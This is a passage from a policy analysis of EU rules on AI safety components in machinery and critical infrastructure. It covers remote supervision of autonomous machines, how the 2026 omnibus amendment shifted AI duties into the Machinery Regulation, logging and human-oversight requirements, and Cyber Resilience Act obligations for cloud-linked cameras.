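The wording on remote orders has a similar flaw. The supervisor may only stop the machine, start it, or move it to a safe position and state, and only while they can see the working area, directly or through a camera. Read literally, this would prevent a supervisor whose video feed had failed from sending a stop command. The restriction makes sense for starting and moving but not for stopping. The machine's own emergency stop devices must work at all times, but someone has to be close enough to press them.

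These limits would also rule out some kinds of remote help. A supervisor could confirm that a stationary vehicle may start again, but apparently couldn't steer it around an obstacle so it can continue its work. Section 3.2.4 doesn't limit how many machines one person may supervise, so a plant has to work out the staffing for itself. Six people looking after 200 vehicles could satisfy the section's wording and still leave the last vehicle waiting almost an hour after a power cut.

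### How AI in machinery left most of the AI Act

Under the original AI Act, an AI system that performed a safety function in a machine would have had to meet the Act's high-risk requirements as well as those of the Machinery Regulation. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, moved machinery to a list of products to which only a few articles of the AI Act apply, mainly those on classification, testing and amendments to other laws.

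The AI Act's high-risk requirements are supposed to return through the Machinery Regulation. The Commission must add them to Annex III of that regulation through delegated acts, which are detailed rules it adopts under powers from Parliament and the member states' governments. These acts must reflect the AI Act's requirements for the system itself, including risk management, data quality, logs and human oversight, as well as four of its articles, which cover quality management, keeping logs, monitoring after sale and reporting serious incidents.

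These delegated acts must apply by 2 August 2028. Ståhl and Romani reported in August 2026 that the Commission had begun the process, but no draft appears to be public as of early December. The provisions reproduced in *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* give Parliament and the Council two months to object to an act, which can be extended by another two. To be sure of meeting the deadline, the Commission would have to adopt the acts by about the start of April 2028. If it waited that long, manufacturers could have only four months between adoption and the deadline.

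In the meantime, if a manufacturer follows technical standards written for the AI Act, authorities will presume that its AI meets the corresponding machinery requirements. This helps only once those standards exist, and their delay was one reason the high-risk duties were postponed.

### The case for the change and the unions' objections

The manufacturers' main argument was that they would have to prove the same thing twice. *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), by EUROGIP, a French organisation that follows occupational safety in Europe, includes the example of a vision system that detects people. The manufacturer could have needed one assessment of the AI under the AI Act and another of the whole machine under the Machinery Regulation, but should now need only the second. The law firm Cooley also describes the change as ending a dual obligation.

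The argument has some force. The two laws would have set different retention periods for logs from the same camera, for example, and a small manufacturer has limited staff for such paperwork. But the amending regulation itself weakens the argument. Its introduction says that the AI Act adds to the requirements of existing product law "without duplicating them", and lists three provisions that let a company combine its assessments. Ståhl and Romani also point out that the AI Act already had ways to avoid duplication.

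The machinery change came late. The original proposal's title, as given in the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026), mentions amendments to the AI Act and aviation law but not to the Machinery Regulation. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, by KAN, a German body that represents occupational safety interests in standardisation, says the change was presented at short notice and was contentious for a long time. Parliament adopted the package by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions.

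Ståhl and Romani object that the move leaves workers without AI-specific legal protection until the delegated acts apply. They are right that nobody knows how completely the requirements will carry over, and that a standard can't create a protection that the law lacks. But they overstate what the move itself took away. The same amendment postponed the AI Act's duties for AI in all regulated products to 2 August 2028. Without the move, those duties would have started for machinery on the same day by which the replacement rules must apply. The extra year of waiting therefore comes from the postponement rather than the move. The Machinery Regulation also has some requirements of its own for self-evolving systems, including the decision records and the independent assessment.

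They also worry that lawmakers will narrow the definition of a "safety component", so that systems such as AI-supported braking fall outside the high-risk rules. The current definition covers any component meant to reduce a risk to people or property, and any whose failure would endanger them. Emergency braking clearly meets it. If a manufacturer marketed the safety camera as a way to speed up the line, the camera would probably still meet the second part of the definition.

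A stronger objection is that the delegated acts may leave out the duties of companies that use the machines. The AI Act requires users of high-risk systems to assign competent people to oversee them, keep the logs they control and inform workers before introducing such a system. The article with these duties isn't on the list of provisions that the delegated acts must reflect, and the Machinery Regulation is mostly about manufacturers. Member states can set their own rules to protect people who use machines, so warehouse workers in one country could have better access to information than those in another.

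### Power, water and heating from December 2027

The AI Act's full set of high-risk duties still applies to AI systems intended as safety components in road traffic, in critical digital infrastructure and in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. A model that monitors a district heating network and closes a valve when the pressure gets too high would probably qualify, but a 30-day forecast of generator failures used only to plan maintenance probably wouldn't.

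These duties were due to apply in August 2026, but the 2026 amendment moved them to 2 December 2027. From that date, the system must be able to record events automatically throughout its life. Its provider and the company using it must each keep the logs they control for at least six months.

| | Machinery Regulation, for self-evolving safety systems | AI Act, for critical infrastructure |
|---|---|---|
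| Content of records | Data on safety-related decisions | Events that help to identify risks and monitor the system |
| Minimum period | One year | Six months |
| Who has duties | Manufacturer | Provider and the company that uses the system |
| Purpose of records | Showing an authority that the machine conforms | Monitoring by provider and user, as well as checks by authorities |
| Human control | Remote supervision of autonomous mobile machines | People who can disregard, override or stop the system |

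The AI Act sets a shorter minimum retention period, but the logs it requires are more useful to a plant because the plant must itself monitor the system and keep them. An investigator at a heating company would therefore know whom to ask for the logs.

The AI Act requires the provider to design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, notice when it isn't working properly and stop it. The company using the system has to assign oversight to people with the right training and authority. They don't have to approve each decision. This suits a valve that must close within a second, because the operator can review its behaviour afterwards and switch the model off. But it doesn't guarantee that anyone will notice a mistake in time.

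Systems sold before December 2027, and later units of the same type and model, are exempt from these rules until their design changes significantly, which may take years. Utilities will probably retrain these systems several times in that period, and it isn't clear when retraining counts as a significant design change.

It is also unclear which law governs a model that protects a steam turbine in a heating plant, because the turbine is a machine and also supplies heat. If the machinery rules take precedence, the plant avoids the AI Act's duties for users, even though a failure there could affect thousands of people. The Commission could settle this in its guidelines.

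### The manufacturer's cloud as part of the product

The Cyber Resilience Act covers the remote part of some hybrid edge systems. It treats remote data processing as part of a product if the manufacturer designed the software for it, or had someone else do so, and the product couldn't perform one of its functions without that processing. A camera maker whose cloud service runs the model therefore has to secure that service as well as the camera.

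If Verkada sold its cameras under this law, its central service would be part of the product, because customers couldn't watch live video remotely without it. But if a plant wrote its own model and ran it on rented cloud computers, the camera maker wouldn't be responsible for those computers.

In the hybrid arrangement, it is less clear whether the cloud service is part of the product, because the safety camera can detect people without it and the service only retrains and monitors the model. The answer depends on whether receiving new models counts as one of the camera's functions. It probably does if the manufacturer sells the camera on the promise of regular improvements. The European Commission says its draft guidance on the Act attracted more than 250 responses, and it planned to publish the final version in summer 2026.

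As adopted in 2024, the Act has required manufacturers since 11 September 2026 to send the authorities a first warning within 24 hours of learning that a flaw in one of their products is being actively exploited, even if the product is older. This would apply to the Siemens login flaw if someone exploited it today. Most other requirements apply to products sold from 11 December 2027. Manufacturers will then have to provide security updates for as long as they expect customers to use the product, normally at least five years. This would help plants that buy products like Siemens' Device Kit from then on, but not those that already own the unmaintained versions.

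The Machinery Regulation's security rules start almost 11 months before these requirements. Many manufacturers asked the European Commission to delay sections 1.1.9 and 1.2.1 so that the dates would match, but at the April meeting the Commission foresaw no delay. The request is reasonable, since manufacturers may have to redesign the same controller twice. But a machine sold in 2027 without any record of software changes could still be in use in 2042.

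The Cyber Resilience Act requires products to record security-related activity, such as access to data or changes to functions, but unlike the Machinery Regulation, it lets the user opt out. If a user does, the machine must still record the evidence that the Machinery Regulation requires, so its manufacturer will need to keep the two kinds of record separate or limit what the user can disable.
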